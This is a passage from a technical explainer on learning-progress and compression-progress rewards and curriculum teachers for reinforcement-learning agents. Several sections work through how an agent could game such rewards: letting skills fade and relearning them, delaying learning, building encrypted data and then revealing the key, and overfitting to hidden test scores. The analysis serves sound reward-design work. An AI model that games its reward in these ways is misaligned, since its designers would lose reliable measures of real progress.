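| Total | | | | 0 | 0.8 |

If the program keeps the old record, the robot loses 0.8 in reward on its first two visits and earns it back as it relearns. In the last column, the designer measures the window in clock time instead of visits, and the robot stays away until its old errors expire. The program then starts from a new baseline, so the robot keeps the whole 0.8 it earns by relearning.

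Penalizing forgetting when the robot returns to a region has drawbacks too. A robot that never goes back is never penalized for what it forgot. And because these robots preferred the region where recent progress was greatest, a robot that went back once would measure a progress of −0.3 and go elsewhere, just when the skill needed practice. It would recover the skill only if random actions brought it back a few more times.

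### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues' method, Learning Progress Monitoring, replaces the record of past errors with a second neural network.

1. The agent acts, and the prediction model's forecast of the next observation turns out to be more or less wrong. The program takes the logarithm of the mean squared error.
2. It stores the observation, the action and this error in a queue of fixed length, discarding the oldest entry once the queue is full.
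3. The second network, the error model, estimates from the observation and action how large the error would have been before the prediction model's latest update. The reward is this estimate minus the actual error, or zero if the queue has not yet filled.
4. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the agent on the weighted sum of this reward and any outside reward.
5. At regular intervals, the program retrains the prediction model on stored experience and the error model on the queue. The errors in the queue date from before this update, so the error model learns how well the old prediction model did.

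The logarithm makes the reward depend on the ratio of the two errors. Halving an error earns about 0.69 (using natural logarithms) whether the error falls from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.008 to 0.004. The logarithm also removes one of the conditions for a bounded total reward. An error can't fall below zero, but its logarithm has no lower limit, so in principle an agent could keep earning reward by improving a prediction that was already good enough.

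The evidence that the method handles noise is fairly strong. In the test with digit images, the rewards for a predictable transition and a random one both reached zero after about 150 training steps. A competing method that tries to estimate the noise and subtract it took about 400 steps, and until then it rewarded the random transition more. In the three-room maze, which has 2,176 reachable positions, the agent visited an average of 1,434 when one wall showed flickering pixels and 1,340 when one of its actions replaced the view with a random photograph, the best result in both cases. Without noise, a method that rewards observations unlike earlier ones did slightly better than the others, with 1,276.

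The same trade-off appears in a task with a car in a valley. Without noise, the agent covered 76.5% of the possible combinations of position and speed, which was less than four of its six rivals covered. With noise, it covered 67.0%, while the best rival covered 61.0%. That lead is uncertain because there were only five runs and the agent's coverage had a standard deviation of 14.6 points. On Atari games, the agent had the highest score in four of six game versions.

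Hou and colleagues also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the reward is at least a constant multiple of the information gain, and that each is zero when the other is. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but a lower bound doesn't establish that, since a larger reward could still come with a smaller gain. Their information gain is a KL divergence, so it would count relearning as well as learning.

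The reward the method would give after forgetting depends on the error model. The queue held 100 entries in the maze and 128 in the Atari games, and an agent that spends a few hundred steps in another room replaces all of them. Suppose its error in the first room was 0.2 when it left and is 0.8 when it returns. If the error model's estimate for that room is still 0.2, the agent receives a penalty of 1.39 for each step there. But the error model is also a neural network, and since the agent left, the program has trained it only on errors from elsewhere. If its estimate has drifted to 0.8, there is no penalty.

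Even a correct penalty for forgetting may not equal the later reward for relearning, because the agent receives them at every step it takes in the room, not once per update. Suppose the error falls from 0.8 to 0.4 at the first update after the agent returns, and to 0.2 at the second. The agent loses 1.39 per step before the first update, then gains 0.69 per step between the two updates and again after the second, until the error model catches up. With equal numbers of steps in the three periods, the amounts cancel. If the agent takes 10 steps in the room in the first period and 60 in each of the others, it loses 13.9 and gains 83.2. An agent could therefore gain reward by staying away from a forgotten room until its predictions there begin to improve. That improvement could come from retraining on stored experience, which doesn't require the agent to be in the room.

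None of the published experiments tests this. Retraining on stored experience is also a form of replay, so an agent with a large store of old transitions may rarely forget enough to earn reward by relearning.

### Everything the agent has experienced

An alternative is to keep all the data and measure progress on the whole of it. This was the original theoretical proposal. Schmidhuber describes the agent's world model as a *compressor*, a program that stores the agent's history in fewer bits by exploiting its regularities. A good predictor can serve as one, because the program needs few bits to record events that the predictor considered likely. Write C(p, h) for the number of bits that compressor p needs for history h. The agent's reward after step t + 1 is

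C(p(t), h(t+1)) − C(p(t+1), h(t+1))

where p(t) is the old compressor, p(t+1) is the new one, and h(t+1) is everything the agent has experienced up to that point. The history is the same in both terms. Schmidhuber insists on this: both compressors have to face the same data, "namely, the history so far". If the old compressor faced the old history and the new one the longer history, the agent would lose reward whenever it saw anything new, because a longer history takes more bits.

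The history in the formula grows from one step to the next, so the terms don't cancel as they do on a fixed test. To find the total, split the first term in two. The old compressor's cost for the longer history is its cost for the previous history plus its cost for the new item:

C(p(t), h(t+1)) = C(p(t), h(t)) + cost of the new item to p(t)

The costs of the whole history now cancel between steps, apart from the first and last. If the history starts out empty, and leaving aside the size of the compressor itself, the total reward is

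(sum of each item's cost when the agent first met it) − (final cost of the whole history)

White noise contributes nothing, since it takes as many bits to encode at the end as at the beginning. A learnable pattern contributes the bits that the agent has learned to save. Losing a skill and relearning it doesn't change the contribution of any item already in the history, because only the item's first and final encoded lengths count.

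That leaves the items that arrive while the agent has forgotten. In the following example, which is not Schmidhuber's and uses invented numbers, the agent meets a series of items that share a pattern. Each item takes 1 bit to encode if the agent knows the pattern and 5 bits if it doesn't. The agent knows the pattern and has 11 items in its history. If it forgets the pattern, each item takes 4 more bits, so the agent loses 44 bits of reward. A twelfth item then arrives, and the agent relearns the pattern. Each of the 12 items now takes 4 fewer bits, so the agent earns 48. The net reward is 4 bits, although the agent knows no more than it would have without the cycle. This reward comes from the twelfth item, which first took 5 bits to encode instead of 1.

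Discounting can remove this net gain. The 48 bits come one step after the 44-bit loss, so their discounted value is 48γ, which is less than 44 when γ is below about 0.92. Longer histories need less discounting. With n items in the history, the cycle loses reward whenever γ is below n/(n+1), so at γ = 0.99 it loses reward once the history has more than 99 items. However, Schmidhuber defines the agent's aim as a plain sum of rewards over its lifetime and advises against discounting, which he thinks distorts the real rewards. Without discounting, an agent can gain 4 bits each time it repeats the cycle, however long its history.

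The cycle is still a poor bet for an agent that can't be sure of relearning. It gives up 44 bits for a chance of 48, so it needs a chance of success above about 92%. Putting off learning is simpler and pays more:

| Behaviour over 12 items | Sum of first costs | Final cost | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn after the first item and remember | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| Learn after the first, forget after the eleventh, relearn after the twelfth | 20 | 12 | 8 |
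| Learn only after the twelfth | 60 | 12 | 48 |

Discounting reduces the incentive to delay but doesn't remove it. With γ = 0.9, the agent still earns most by waiting until the ninth or tenth item. An agent may not be able to stop its compressor from learning, but it can often avoid the observation that would make a pattern clear. So the whole-history rule nearly prevents the agent from gaining reward by forgetting, but leaves it more opportunity to gain reward by procrastinating, which a designer is less likely to look for.

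The history also reflects how the agent has spent its time rather than what the designer cares about. If nine-tenths of the history is biting, forgetting how to bash affects only a tenth of the items.

The greatest practical obstacle is that each evaluation takes time proportional to the length of the history, which keeps growing. Schmidhuber proposes running the compressor separately from the rest of the agent. The compressor takes a snapshot of the history, measures how well it compresses that snapshot, trains for a while, and then measures again on the same snapshot. The difference between the two measurements is the agent's reward. This reward may arrive long after the actions that earned it, which makes it harder for the agent to learn which actions those were.

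In his 2010 survey, Schmidhuber acknowledges that his implementations to date had "looked only at parts of the history for efficiency reasons". They therefore only approximated the reward derived above, and how closely depends on which part they used. If it is the most recent part, old skills can fade without penalty, as they do with an expired window. A random sample of the whole history would take less computation than a full evaluation and would give the right penalty on average, as long as the program tests both compressors on the same sample.

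### Puzzles the agent makes for itself

In the example with 12 items, the agent earned reward because it didn't understand new data at first but did later. It can arrange this without forgetting anything. Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, reports a thought experiment by Steve Rayhawk that uses a pseudorandom generator, a short program that expands a secret number, the *seed*, into a longer sequence that looks random. The agent generates 2n bits from a seed of n bits without looking at the seed. It can find no pattern, so storing the sequence takes 2n bits. Once it looks at the seed, it can store just the seed and the generator, which takes about n bits, and it earns about n bits of reward. It can earn as much as it likes by choosing a longer seed.

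Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar objection in 2009, after a talk in which Schmidhuber proposed compression progress as the goal for an AI. He suggested that such an AI would build devices that encrypt long, regular streams of ones and zeros with a secret key and then reveal the key. A million encrypted bits look like noise at first but can be compressed to a few hundred once the agent has the key, so each new key gives the agent a reward of nearly a million bits.

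In both cases, the agent can compress its history better than when it first encountered the data, and signed progress correctly rewards the full improvement. There is no forgetting cycle. The hidden key keeps the agent ignorant until the data has arrived, as forgetting did in the earlier example. Discounting helps less here because the agent incurs no loss before the reward.

Looks points out that Rayhawk's objection depends on whether the agent counts a program's running time as well as its length. If it counts only length, an n-bit seed gives it no advantage. A program can store roughly the first n bits of the sequence, try every possible seed until one reproduces them, and then generate the rest. This program is also about n bits long. No real agent could run such a search, since a seed of only 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible values.

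Schmidhuber's paper also offers a measure that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Under this kind of measure, Looks puts the gain from learning the seed at only about log n bits, but that figure appears to leave out the stored bits. Trying 2ⁿ seeds adds about n bits, and the stored part of the sequence adds another n. The total of about 2n is no better than storing the whole sequence, so learning the seed still saves about n bits, and the objection is as strong as it was for an agent that couldn't search at all.

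Looks does not rely on that calculation, and concludes that the problem is real for agents with limited computing power, which are the ones the theory is for. He proposes weighting progress by how much the data matters, with no weight for pseudorandom sequences and more for things like books and faces. Someone then has to decide in advance which data matters, which is close to writing a test and gives up much of the appeal of a reward that depends only on the agent's own learning.

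Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) propose keeping the reward internal but changing what it measures. In *Position*, they argue that existing measures, including learning progress and compression progress, are "largely post-hoc" because these show how much a system has learned from material only after it has trained on it. A system that creates its own tasks has to choose among them before training, so it needs an estimate of future progress.

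Herrmann and Schmidhuber ask whether past progress can supply that estimate. In their formal model, as a program spends more computing time on some data, the shortest description it can find shrinks in sudden drops, each of which is a discovery. How much further the description should shrink depends on how much effort the program has spent since the last drop. They conclude that such prediction is possible in theory but very sensitive to what sorts of data the world contains. They also note that in practice the estimate goes out of date as the system learns, each true measurement of progress may need a full round of training, and it is hard to tell which examples in a large batch produced the improvement.

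Their model does not allow forgetting. Any description that a program can find in an hour is still available after two, so more computing time can never lengthen the shortest description. A neural network, however, can forget what it has learned. If a designer estimated future progress from the network's recent learning curve, a skill it had just relearned would look like a new one, and the system might therefore choose more of the same material.

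### A test fixed in advance

With a fixed test, the agent doesn't choose the data, so it can't profit from the choice. The telescoping sum then limits the total reward to the real improvement on the test. But a test has a finite number of examples, and the designer wants the agent to improve on the whole range of cases they were drawn from. Mittal and Gupta prove a limit on how far improvement on the test can differ from improvement on that whole range.

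Take the true error of a model to be its average error over the whole range, and its measured error to be the average over the n examples in the test. Let Δ (delta) be the largest gap between measured and true error for any model that the learner could become. Then

total measured reward ≤ true improvement + 2Δ

The total measured reward is the first measured error minus the last, because the intermediate errors cancel. The first can be too high by at most Δ and the last too low by at most Δ, so the total reward overstates the improvement by at most 2Δ, however many steps the agent trains for. If Δ is 0.05, the overstatement is at most 0.1.

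The difficulty lies in knowing Δ. If the learner can become only one of N models, all fixed before anyone draws the test, and the error on any one example lies between 0 and R, then with probability at least 1 − δ

Δ ≤ R √( ln(2N/δ) / 2n )

Mittal and Gupta used an error measure with a maximum of about 4.6. For 1,000 possible models, 512 test examples and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives a Δ of about 0.47, so the reward could overstate improvement by up to 0.94. With a million possible models, this maximum rises only to 1.20. Halving it takes four times as many test examples. In the experiments, the measured gap shrank at almost exactly this rate as the number of test examples grew, although the formula overstates the gap's size.

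Noise in the test data can't keep producing reward for long. Suppose some of the examples are tosses of a fair coin, and the model begins by giving heads a 90% chance. Its average loss is about 1.74 bits per toss. Learning that the coin is fair reduces the loss to 1 bit, for a reward of 0.74 bits, and no further learning can lower it. The same paper proves this limit in general.

To show why the test must be separate from the agent's own training data, Mittal and Gupta trained models on puzzles in which a hidden rule transforms one grid of coloured cells into another. They measured signed progress on both the training data and a fixed test. Progress on the training data added up to between 29 and 30, while the improvement on the test was between 0.72 and 0.74. Measuring progress on the training data therefore overstated the improvement by a factor of about 40.

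The overstatement was just as large with unskewed training data, so it doesn't require an agent that seeks out examples that exaggerate its progress. A likely explanation is that each update improves the model most on the examples it has just seen, and much of that improvement either fails to carry over to other examples or disappears with later updates. Only the disappearance is forgetting, and the experiment does not separate the two effects, so the factor of 40 does not measure how much an agent earns from forgetting and relearning. With the most strongly skewed data, the models did slightly worse on the test at the end than at the start.

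A fixed test can also fail. When Mittal and Gupta trained a model directly on a test of 24 examples, the model memorised them. Its measured progress was 2.39, but it got worse by 1.50 on fresh examples. The theorem still holds in such a case, but Δ is so large that the limit is useless. A big neural network can memorise a small test, which is the main reason the formula for N models gives little reassurance about modern systems.

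A learner that sees its score can still tailor its changes to hidden test examples. In another experiment, a program proposed changes to a model and received the new score each time, but never saw the 200 test examples. A program like this can make small random changes and keep the ones that raise the score. Some of these changes help in general, but others happen to help only on those 200 examples, and over thousands of attempts these chance gains add up. After 8,000 attempts, measured progress exceeded true progress by 3.24. The gap exceeded the threshold, 2Δ = 1.64, in all 20 runs.

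That threshold matches what the formula gives for 8,000 models and a 5% chance of failure. It would be valid if someone had fixed all 8,000 models before drawing the test. But each proposal here depended on earlier scores, so the count has to include every model the program could have reached if the scores had come out differently, which is vastly more than 8,000. The number of attempts is therefore the wrong number to use when the learner receives its reward as it goes along, as is normal in reinforcement learning.

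Mittal and Gupta tried four ways of releasing less information:

| Release of scores | Excess of measured over true progress | Runs above the threshold of 1.64 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score on the same test every time | 3.24 | 20 of 20 |
| Score on a fresh random subset each time | 1.37 | 0 of 20 |
| New score only after a clear improvement on the best so far | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| Rounded score | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
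| A single score | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |

Fresh subsets kept the excess below the threshold but left more than 40% of it. The other three methods removed it completely, but not all of them suit a reward. A single score gives the agent nothing to learn from until the end. Releasing only clear improvements hides losses as well as small gains, so the agent is rewarded only for beating a record. Rounding fits signed progress best because rounded scores telescope just as exact ones do, although the agent gets no reward for gains too small to change the rounded score. A larger test can also keep the excess below the threshold. With 8,000 attempts, the program exceeded the threshold in every run when the test had 800 examples or fewer, and in none when it had 3,200 or more.

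The benefit for learning was modest. In the main comparison, a program used different rewards to divide a model's training among 24 kinds of grid puzzle and 8 sources of pure noise. Rewarding progress on a fixed test led to an accuracy of 38.7%, compared with 37.6% for dividing the time equally and 33.8% for rewarding prediction error. Mittal and Gupta describe the lead in accuracy as narrow and put more emphasis on the reduction in time spent on noise. The program spent 50.4% of training on noise when rewarded for prediction error and 21.9% when rewarded for progress on the fixed test, but only 25% when it divided the time equally. Since equal division trained the model almost as well, the case for a fixed test is that it protects against false progress.

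The guarantee covers only the quantity that the test measures. Mittal and Gupta found that adjusting a model's confidence in its predictions could change its error without changing any of its answers, so a learner can earn reward just by improving its probabilities. They also warn that the test may not include everything the designer cares about. An agent can forget any skill outside the test without losing reward, and it earns nothing for learning one. This is a serious restriction for an agent meant to discover things nobody anticipated.

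A designer might respond by changing the test as the agent develops. The program then has to score the same model on both tests when the change happens, or the agent will gain or lose reward just because the new test is easier or harder. If the designer later brings back a retired test, the program has to compare the model's first new score on that test with its last score before the test was retired. Otherwise the agent can earn reward for relearning, as it can after any reset of the baseline. Even with this comparison, the program penalizes the agent for forgetting only when the test returns.

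## Deciding whether a curriculum should return to fading skills

Suppose a learner's score at addition falls while it practises long division. The teacher sets the *curriculum*, the sequence of tasks, and can return to addition or continue with division. If the teacher ranks tasks by signed progress, addition drops to the bottom, below tasks at which the learner has never scored. Under clipped progress, addition ties with those tasks at zero. Under absolute progress, addition ranks first if its score has fallen far enough.

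Several well-known teachers use absolute progress for this reason. However, absolute progress also gives more reward for a cycle of forgetting and relearning than either of the other rules. Whether that makes it a mistake to use depends on what the program does with the progress value after computing it.

### How a teacher turns progress into a choice

Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, describe four teachers that use absolute progress. The simplest, called Online, works like this:

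1. Before training starts, the teacher gives every task a progress estimate, Q, of zero.
2. It chooses the task whose Q is farthest from zero in either direction. One time in ten, it chooses a task at random instead.
3. The learner trains on that task for a fixed number of steps and then gets a score.
4. The teacher subtracts the learner's score from the last time it trained on the same task. The difference is r.
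5. The teacher sets the new Q to 0.1r plus 0.9 times the old Q, and returns to step 2.

Suppose the learner has nearly mastered long division, so Q for that task has fallen to 0.010, and has never solved a calculus problem, so Q for calculus is zero. Q for addition is also zero because the learner scored a steady 0.95 when the teacher last set it. The learner's addition score has since fallen to 0.65, but the teacher hasn't detected the drop because it measures only the tasks it sets. Eventually the teacher picks addition at random, and after some practice the learner scores 0.70. This makes r equal to 0.70 − 0.95 = −0.25 and changes Q for addition to −0.025. That is farther from zero than 0.010, so the teacher sets addition again.

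The learner then reaches 0.85 on addition, which makes r 0.15 and Q −0.0075. Division's Q is now farther from zero, so the teacher returns to division while addition is still ten points below its old level. The teacher averages the signed changes first and ignores the sign only when it compares tasks, so the recovery cancels part of the loss. As a result, the teacher can stop prioritizing a fading skill before the learner has fully recovered it.

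Another of the four teachers, Sampling, avoids that cancellation. It keeps the last ten changes for each task, draws one at random, and picks the task whose drawn change is largest in either direction. The remaining two fit a straight line through a task's scores and use its slope as r. Window fits the line through the last ten scores, whenever they occurred, so a loss between visits shows up as a falling line. Naive makes the learner practise the task ten times in a row and uses only those ten scores, so it records the recovery from a loss between visits but not the loss itself.

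All of this depends on the teacher detecting that a skill has faded. If it chooses at random among nine tasks in one round out of ten, it will randomly choose any particular task about once in 90 rounds. For learners that train on examples with known answers, Matiisen and colleagues remove this delay by testing every task after each round of training. They considered this impractical for reinforcement learning, where a single test can take a whole episode.

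### Why designers adopted absolute progress

Robotics researchers were already using the absolute value of learning progress. *Accuracy-based Curriculum Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fournier, Chetouani and colleagues, 2018) takes its measure from a 2013 paper by Baranes and Oudeyer on robots that choose their own goals. The program adds up the last N test scores on a task, subtracts the sum of the N scores before those, takes the absolute value and divides by 2N.

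Matiisen and colleagues started from an idealised case where the learner masters one task, its learning curve flattens and the teacher moves on to the next. They point out that in practice, performance on the first task may get worse once the learner mostly practises the second. They therefore switched to the absolute value of the learning curve's slope, so that the teacher would return to a task when performance on it declined.

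The paper's evidence comes from a network that learned to add numbers of up to nine digits. Each method was run three times and judged by how many training steps the network needed to reach 99% accuracy. Ignoring the sign improved almost all the teachers, and in the simpler version of the task the improved teachers beat the best hand-designed curriculum. In another version, the two numbers could differ in length, which made the tasks harder to order. There the hand-designed curriculum was difficult to beat, and choosing tasks uniformly at random was competitive. The paper's conclusion calls the absolute value "crucial", which is a strong claim to base on three runs per method on one kind of problem. A second experiment, with mazes in the video game Minecraft, did not test a signed version for comparison, and its results leave out some unsuccessful runs.

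Fournier and colleagues go further and say that using the absolute value of progress "avoids catastrophic forgetting". They trained a simulated arm to reach a target within one of four tolerances, from 0.05 down to 0.02. Every 1,000 steps, they tested it on ten targets at each tolerance. The teacher then chose a tolerance with probability proportional to the fourth power of its progress, so one with twice the progress was 16 times as likely to be chosen. The arm practised the loose tolerances first and the strict one later, and over ten runs it learned faster than with random choice.

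That experiment was unlikely to show forgetting, though. According to the paper, a movement that meets a strict requirement also meets every looser one, so an arm that trains only on the strictest distance is still practising the others.

Two systems from 2019 brought the idea into wider use. CURIOUS, by Colas and colleagues, treats a recent decline as a sign that renewed practice may help, according to *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026). ALP-GMM, by Portelas and colleagues, applies absolute progress to tasks that vary continuously, such as obstacle courses for a walking robot. *Self-Paced Absolute Learning Progress as a Regularized Approach to Curriculum Learning* (Scheler, Niehues and Klink, 2023) describes the method. After each attempt, the program finds the most similar earlier task and takes the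 absolute difference between the two rewards. It then fits a set of bell curves over the range of tasks, concentrated where these differences are large, and draws most new tasks from them and the rest at random.

### The Minecraft curriculum

OpenAI's *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest record of a curriculum going through forgetting cycles. The researchers trained an agent to collect any of 107 Minecraft items on request, from dirt, which lies on the surface, to diamond, which requires a long chain of mining and tool-making. The agent had five minutes of game time for each request, and the researchers counted an item as learned once the agent succeeded in collecting it more than 5% of the time.

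They chose progress over the success rate because a middling success rate does not mean there is anything left to learn. An agent can collect jungle planks only if it starts in a jungle. If it starts there 20% of the time, its success rate cannot rise above 20%, however skilled it becomes. A teacher that chose tasks of medium difficulty would keep assigning this one indefinitely, even after the agent had mastered it.

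The program measures progress on each item using two running averages of success. The fast one follows the agent's recent results, and the slow one is a running average of the fast one. Progress is the fast average minus the slow one. Both have a time scale of 1,250 optimiser steps (updates of the network's weights). Suppose success on an item jumps from zero to 50% and stays there. After 1,250 steps, the fast average is about 32% and the slow one 13%, so progress is 18 percentage points. After 5,000 steps, both are close to 50%, and progress is less than 4 points. A fall of the same size gives the same progress figures with a minus sign.

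The program then enlarges changes at low success rates, because the aim was to learn many items rather than perfect a few. Finally, it gives 90% of practice to the roughly one fifth of items with the largest progress, according to the paper's main text.

The experimenters compared five treatments. Some of them added an exploration bonus, an extra reward for collecting items other than the requested one.

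| How the program chose items | Exploration bonus | Items learned |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | None | 17 |
| Uniformly at random | For all items | 43 |
| Uniformly at random | Only for items not yet reliable | About 70 |
| By clipped progress | Only for items not yet reliable | 79 |
| By absolute progress | Only for items not yet reliable | 82 |

Most of the gain came from the bonus, which raised the number of items the agent could collect from 17 to about 70 without any curriculum. Choosing tasks by progress added about a dozen more. Clipped and absolute progress reached almost the same final count, but with clipped progress the count repeatedly dropped sharply and then recovered during training.

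Kanitscheider and colleagues explain the drops with an example. An agent that has already learned to mine gets slightly better at collecting saplings, so the teacher sets saplings more often and the agent spends more time on the surface. There it also gets better at collecting other surface items, so the teacher sets more of those too. Meanwhile the agent rarely goes underground and forgets how to collect the items there when asked. Its success at those items falls, but clipped progress counts each fall as zero, so the falls don't lead the teacher to set those items more often. The total drops so far because only 24 of the 107 items are surface items.

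After another 1,000 to 2,000 optimiser steps, the teacher measured positive progress on underground items and set more of them, and the agent soon recovered them. Kanitscheider and colleagues take the fast recovery as a sign that much of the skill was still latent in the network. The two averages probably explain much of the delay before the recovery. Suppose success on an underground item drops from 50% to zero and returns to 50% after 1,250 steps. The slow average still reflects the earlier success, so the fast average overtakes it only about 730 steps after the return, almost 2,000 steps after the drop. Until then clipped progress is zero, and any improvement has to come from the few underground tasks that the teacher still sets.

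With absolute progress, the same fall makes the teacher return to the underground tasks while the agent still has some of the skill. The large cycles did not appear in that run. Occasional practice was enough to keep old skills, and it took much less training than practising everything equally.

Kanitscheider and colleagues plotted only one run per treatment, because each run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors. They report little variation between runs, but they label the paper "partial work" and acknowledge that it lacks comparisons and ablations (tests that remove one component at a time). The evidence that cycles occurred is fairly good, because several cycles within one run are harder to attribute to chance than a single dip would be. The evidence for their cause is weaker, because nobody intervened to break the proposed loop, for instance by forcing the agent to stay underground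 while the teacher asked for saplings.

With clipped progress, skills faded from lack of practice, not because anything in the system forgot them in order to earn reward. The agent earned reward for items, and the teacher followed a fixed formula without looking ahead.

### Choosing by absolute progress without paying for it

Matiisen and colleagues use progress in two ways. They define the teacher's reward as the signed change in score since the learner last trained on the task. When these changes are summed over a whole run, the intermediate scores cancel, so maximising the total means maximising the learner's final scores on all tasks. But training a teacher to maximise that total would take many complete training runs, and they wanted to train the learner in one. They therefore used a simple rule to pick each task, and they ignore the sign only in this rule.

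A nurse might sensibly check first on the patients whose temperatures have changed most in either direction, because a falling temperature may need attention as much as a rising one. But if the hospital paid her for every degree of change, she would earn more from patients who kept falling ill and recovering, so she would have a reason to want more of the change she was measuring.

A teacher that maximised absolute progress over many rounds would be rewarded for letting a skill fade and then reteaching it. A teacher that only ranks tasks for the next round gains nothing from this cycle. If performance on one task falls sharply, the teacher selects that task next, and practice then stops the fall.

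The ranking also helps a teacher estimate how much the learner would improve at each task by practising it next. A score that has risen by 0.3 during practice will often rise further, and one that has fallen by 0.3 during neglect can often recover by about as much. The size of the past change is therefore a rough guide to the available gain in both cases, whereas the signed change would predict that practising a neglected skill makes it worse.

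The forecast fails when practising one skill causes the loss of another. For the robot whose single network lost biting whenever it practised bashing, and lost bashing whenever it practised biting, both skills show absolute progress of 0.6 in every round. A teacher that picks the largest change would alternate between them and neglect a third skill that was improving by 0.1 per round. It helps if the teacher spreads each round over several tasks, because practising biting and bashing in the same round might let the network learn both.

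Absolute progress also protects a skill only while the skill is changing. In the Minecraft program, a sudden fall from 50% to zero registers as 18 points of progress after 1,250 steps but less than 2 after 6,250. If the teacher has not restored the skill by then, the item looks the same as one the agent has never been able to collect. To tell the two apart, the teacher needs some random practice or a record of the agent's best past score.

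A designer can use absolute progress to choose the tasks and signed progress to judge the result. This becomes dangerous if somebody later trains the teacher by reinforcement learning with absolute progress as its reward.

### When a large change is not learning

Scheler and colleagues raise another objection to absolute progress. They argue that a large difference between two rewards may not reflect any real learning. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 20 on an early attempt at a high obstacle, then learns to walk well on lower ones. When it next meets a high obstacle, it earns 80. ALP-GMM compares the two rewards, records progress of 60 and sets more high obstacles, although the robot was only using a skill it had already learned on the lower ones.

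A fall in reward from 80 to 20 would also give a figure of 60, and it would be a good reason to practise. A teacher could tell these cases apart by keeping the sign of the first change after a long absence. A rise suggests that the skill has carried over from other tasks and may need little practice, while a fall suggests that it has faded.

Scheler and colleagues instead shrink differences between low rewards, which is the opposite of the Minecraft weighting. They reason that an agent can often get from a very low reward to a low one by reusing simple behaviour, but rarely from a high reward to a higher one. The table applies both formulas to the same changes, with success and reward scaled from 0 to 1 and Scheler and colleagues' adjustable parameter set to 0.5.

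| Change, in either direction | Minecraft weighting | Self-paced weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.294 | 0.041 |
| Between 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.033 | 0.135 |

A strong skill that slips from 0.9 to 0.7 gets little attention under the first weighting and much more under the second. The Minecraft weighting suits a designer who wants the agent to succeed at least occasionally at as many tasks as possible. It would be a poor choice for a robot that must stay reliable at tasks it can already do.

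The evidence for the self-paced version is thin. The method began as a student project, and some of its results come from only three runs. It clearly beat ALP-GMM only in a toy environment, where a task's score rises each time the teacher picks it and there is no forgetting to prevent. It reached a similar level to ALP-GMM sooner with a simulated walker, and there was little difference between the two in a ball-catching task.

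It also oscillated. The program switches the weighting off when the average reward passes a chosen level and on again when the reward drops below that level, and in the ball-catching task it kept switching back and forth. Scheler and colleagues warn that the learner can get stuck alternating between easy tasks it has already mastered and short spells of harder ones. They suggest keeping a separate record for each part of the task range, so that the teacher keeps the old result for each part until it returns to that part. Oudeyer and colleagues' robots kept such records.

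*Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020) raises two further objections, using a pair of tasks in which learning A makes B easier. When the learner is almost perfect at A, its score there still changes a little while its score at B remains zero, so the teacher keeps setting A. At the start, both scores are zero and absolute progress can't rank the tasks, so the learner spends half its time on B before it is ready, and this waste grows with the number of tasks.

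Measurement noise makes the first problem worse, because ignoring the sign of the change turns every fluctuation into apparent progress. In Fournier and colleagues' experiment, each score came from ten targets. If the arm's true success rate stays at 50% and each half of the window contains three scores, chance alone produces an average progress of about 0.05 by their formula, as much as a real rise of ten percentage points between the halves.

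Taking more measurements reduces the noise, and so does comparing scores that are further apart in time. Kanitscheider and colleagues derive the best interval for a comparison of two averages. Let σ² be the variance of a single measurement, n the number of measurements in each average, and c the rate at which the slope of the learning curve is changing. The expected squared error of the estimated slope is then approximately

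2σ²/(nΔt²) + c²Δt²/4

where Δt is the interval. A short interval makes the first term large, because the program mostly measures noise. A long one makes the second term large, because the slope has changed in the meantime. The total is smallest when

Δt = (8σ²/(nc²))^(1/4)

Because of the fourth root, a designer needs 16 times as many measurements to halve the best interval. So a teacher with only a few test results per task has to compare scores over a long period, and may not notice forgetting until the skill is mostly gone.

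### Curricula that use language models

Measuring every skill often enough becomes harder as the number of tasks grows. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for an agent that is a small language model and pursues goals written in words. A second copy of the model learns to estimate the probability that the agent will succeed at any goal. The program stores earlier versions of this estimator and takes the absolute difference between the current and an older estimate for the same goal. It then chooses goals in proportion to these differences, except for a share chosen at random, which shrinks to 20%. The agent therefore returns to goals when its estimated competence at them falls, and Gaven and colleagues say they use the absolute value to track "both progress and forgetting".

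Unlike a separate record for each goal, the estimator can generalise. If the agent gets better at growing one plant, the estimate for a similar plant rises as well. The test used a text game with 25,000 goals, 80% of them impossible. Over 500,000 episodes, each goal gets an average of 20 attempts, too few for a reliable record of each. MAGELLAN was the only method to exceed 90% success in every category of possible goal without human help in grouping the goals. A version with expert-made groups learned faster because it could set aside all the impossible goals at once. Each method had eight runs.

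Gaven and colleagues compared MAGELLAN with other uses of absolute progress and with uniform choice, so their main results don't show how much of the benefit came from responding to declines. MAGELLAN may also miss some declines, because its estimator trains only on recent episodes. Goals that involve growing a carnivore make up 0.1% of the total, so the random choices produce one about every 5,000 episodes. If the agent stops practising them and loses the skill, the estimator may have almost no failures to learn from. The estimator is a neural network, so its estimate could also drift without any change in the agent, and the program would count the drift as progress. A small amount of direct testing on old goals would guard against both errors.

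Pappalardo and colleagues instead use a language model to predict which skills are worth learning because they help with others. Their agent plays Craftax, a survival game in which they defined 256 goals, such as holding 64 pieces of wood or reaching the dungeon. Before training, the language model predicts which goals would help with which others. During training, the teacher fits a line through the agent's recent scores at each goal and takes the square root of the absolute slope. It multiplies the result by a value that combines the goal's own importance with its predicted usefulness for goals the agent has not yet mastered.

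The teacher handles a long absence in much the same way as Oudeyer and colleagues' robots. If the agent last tried a goal too long ago, the teacher keeps the old score and treats it as 12 rounds old. Suppose the agent's success rate on such a goal has fallen from 90% to 30%. The slope is −0.05 per round, and the square root of its size is about 0.22. For a new skill that improves by 0.01 per round, the square root is 0.1, so the faded skill has more than twice the priority if both are equally valuable.

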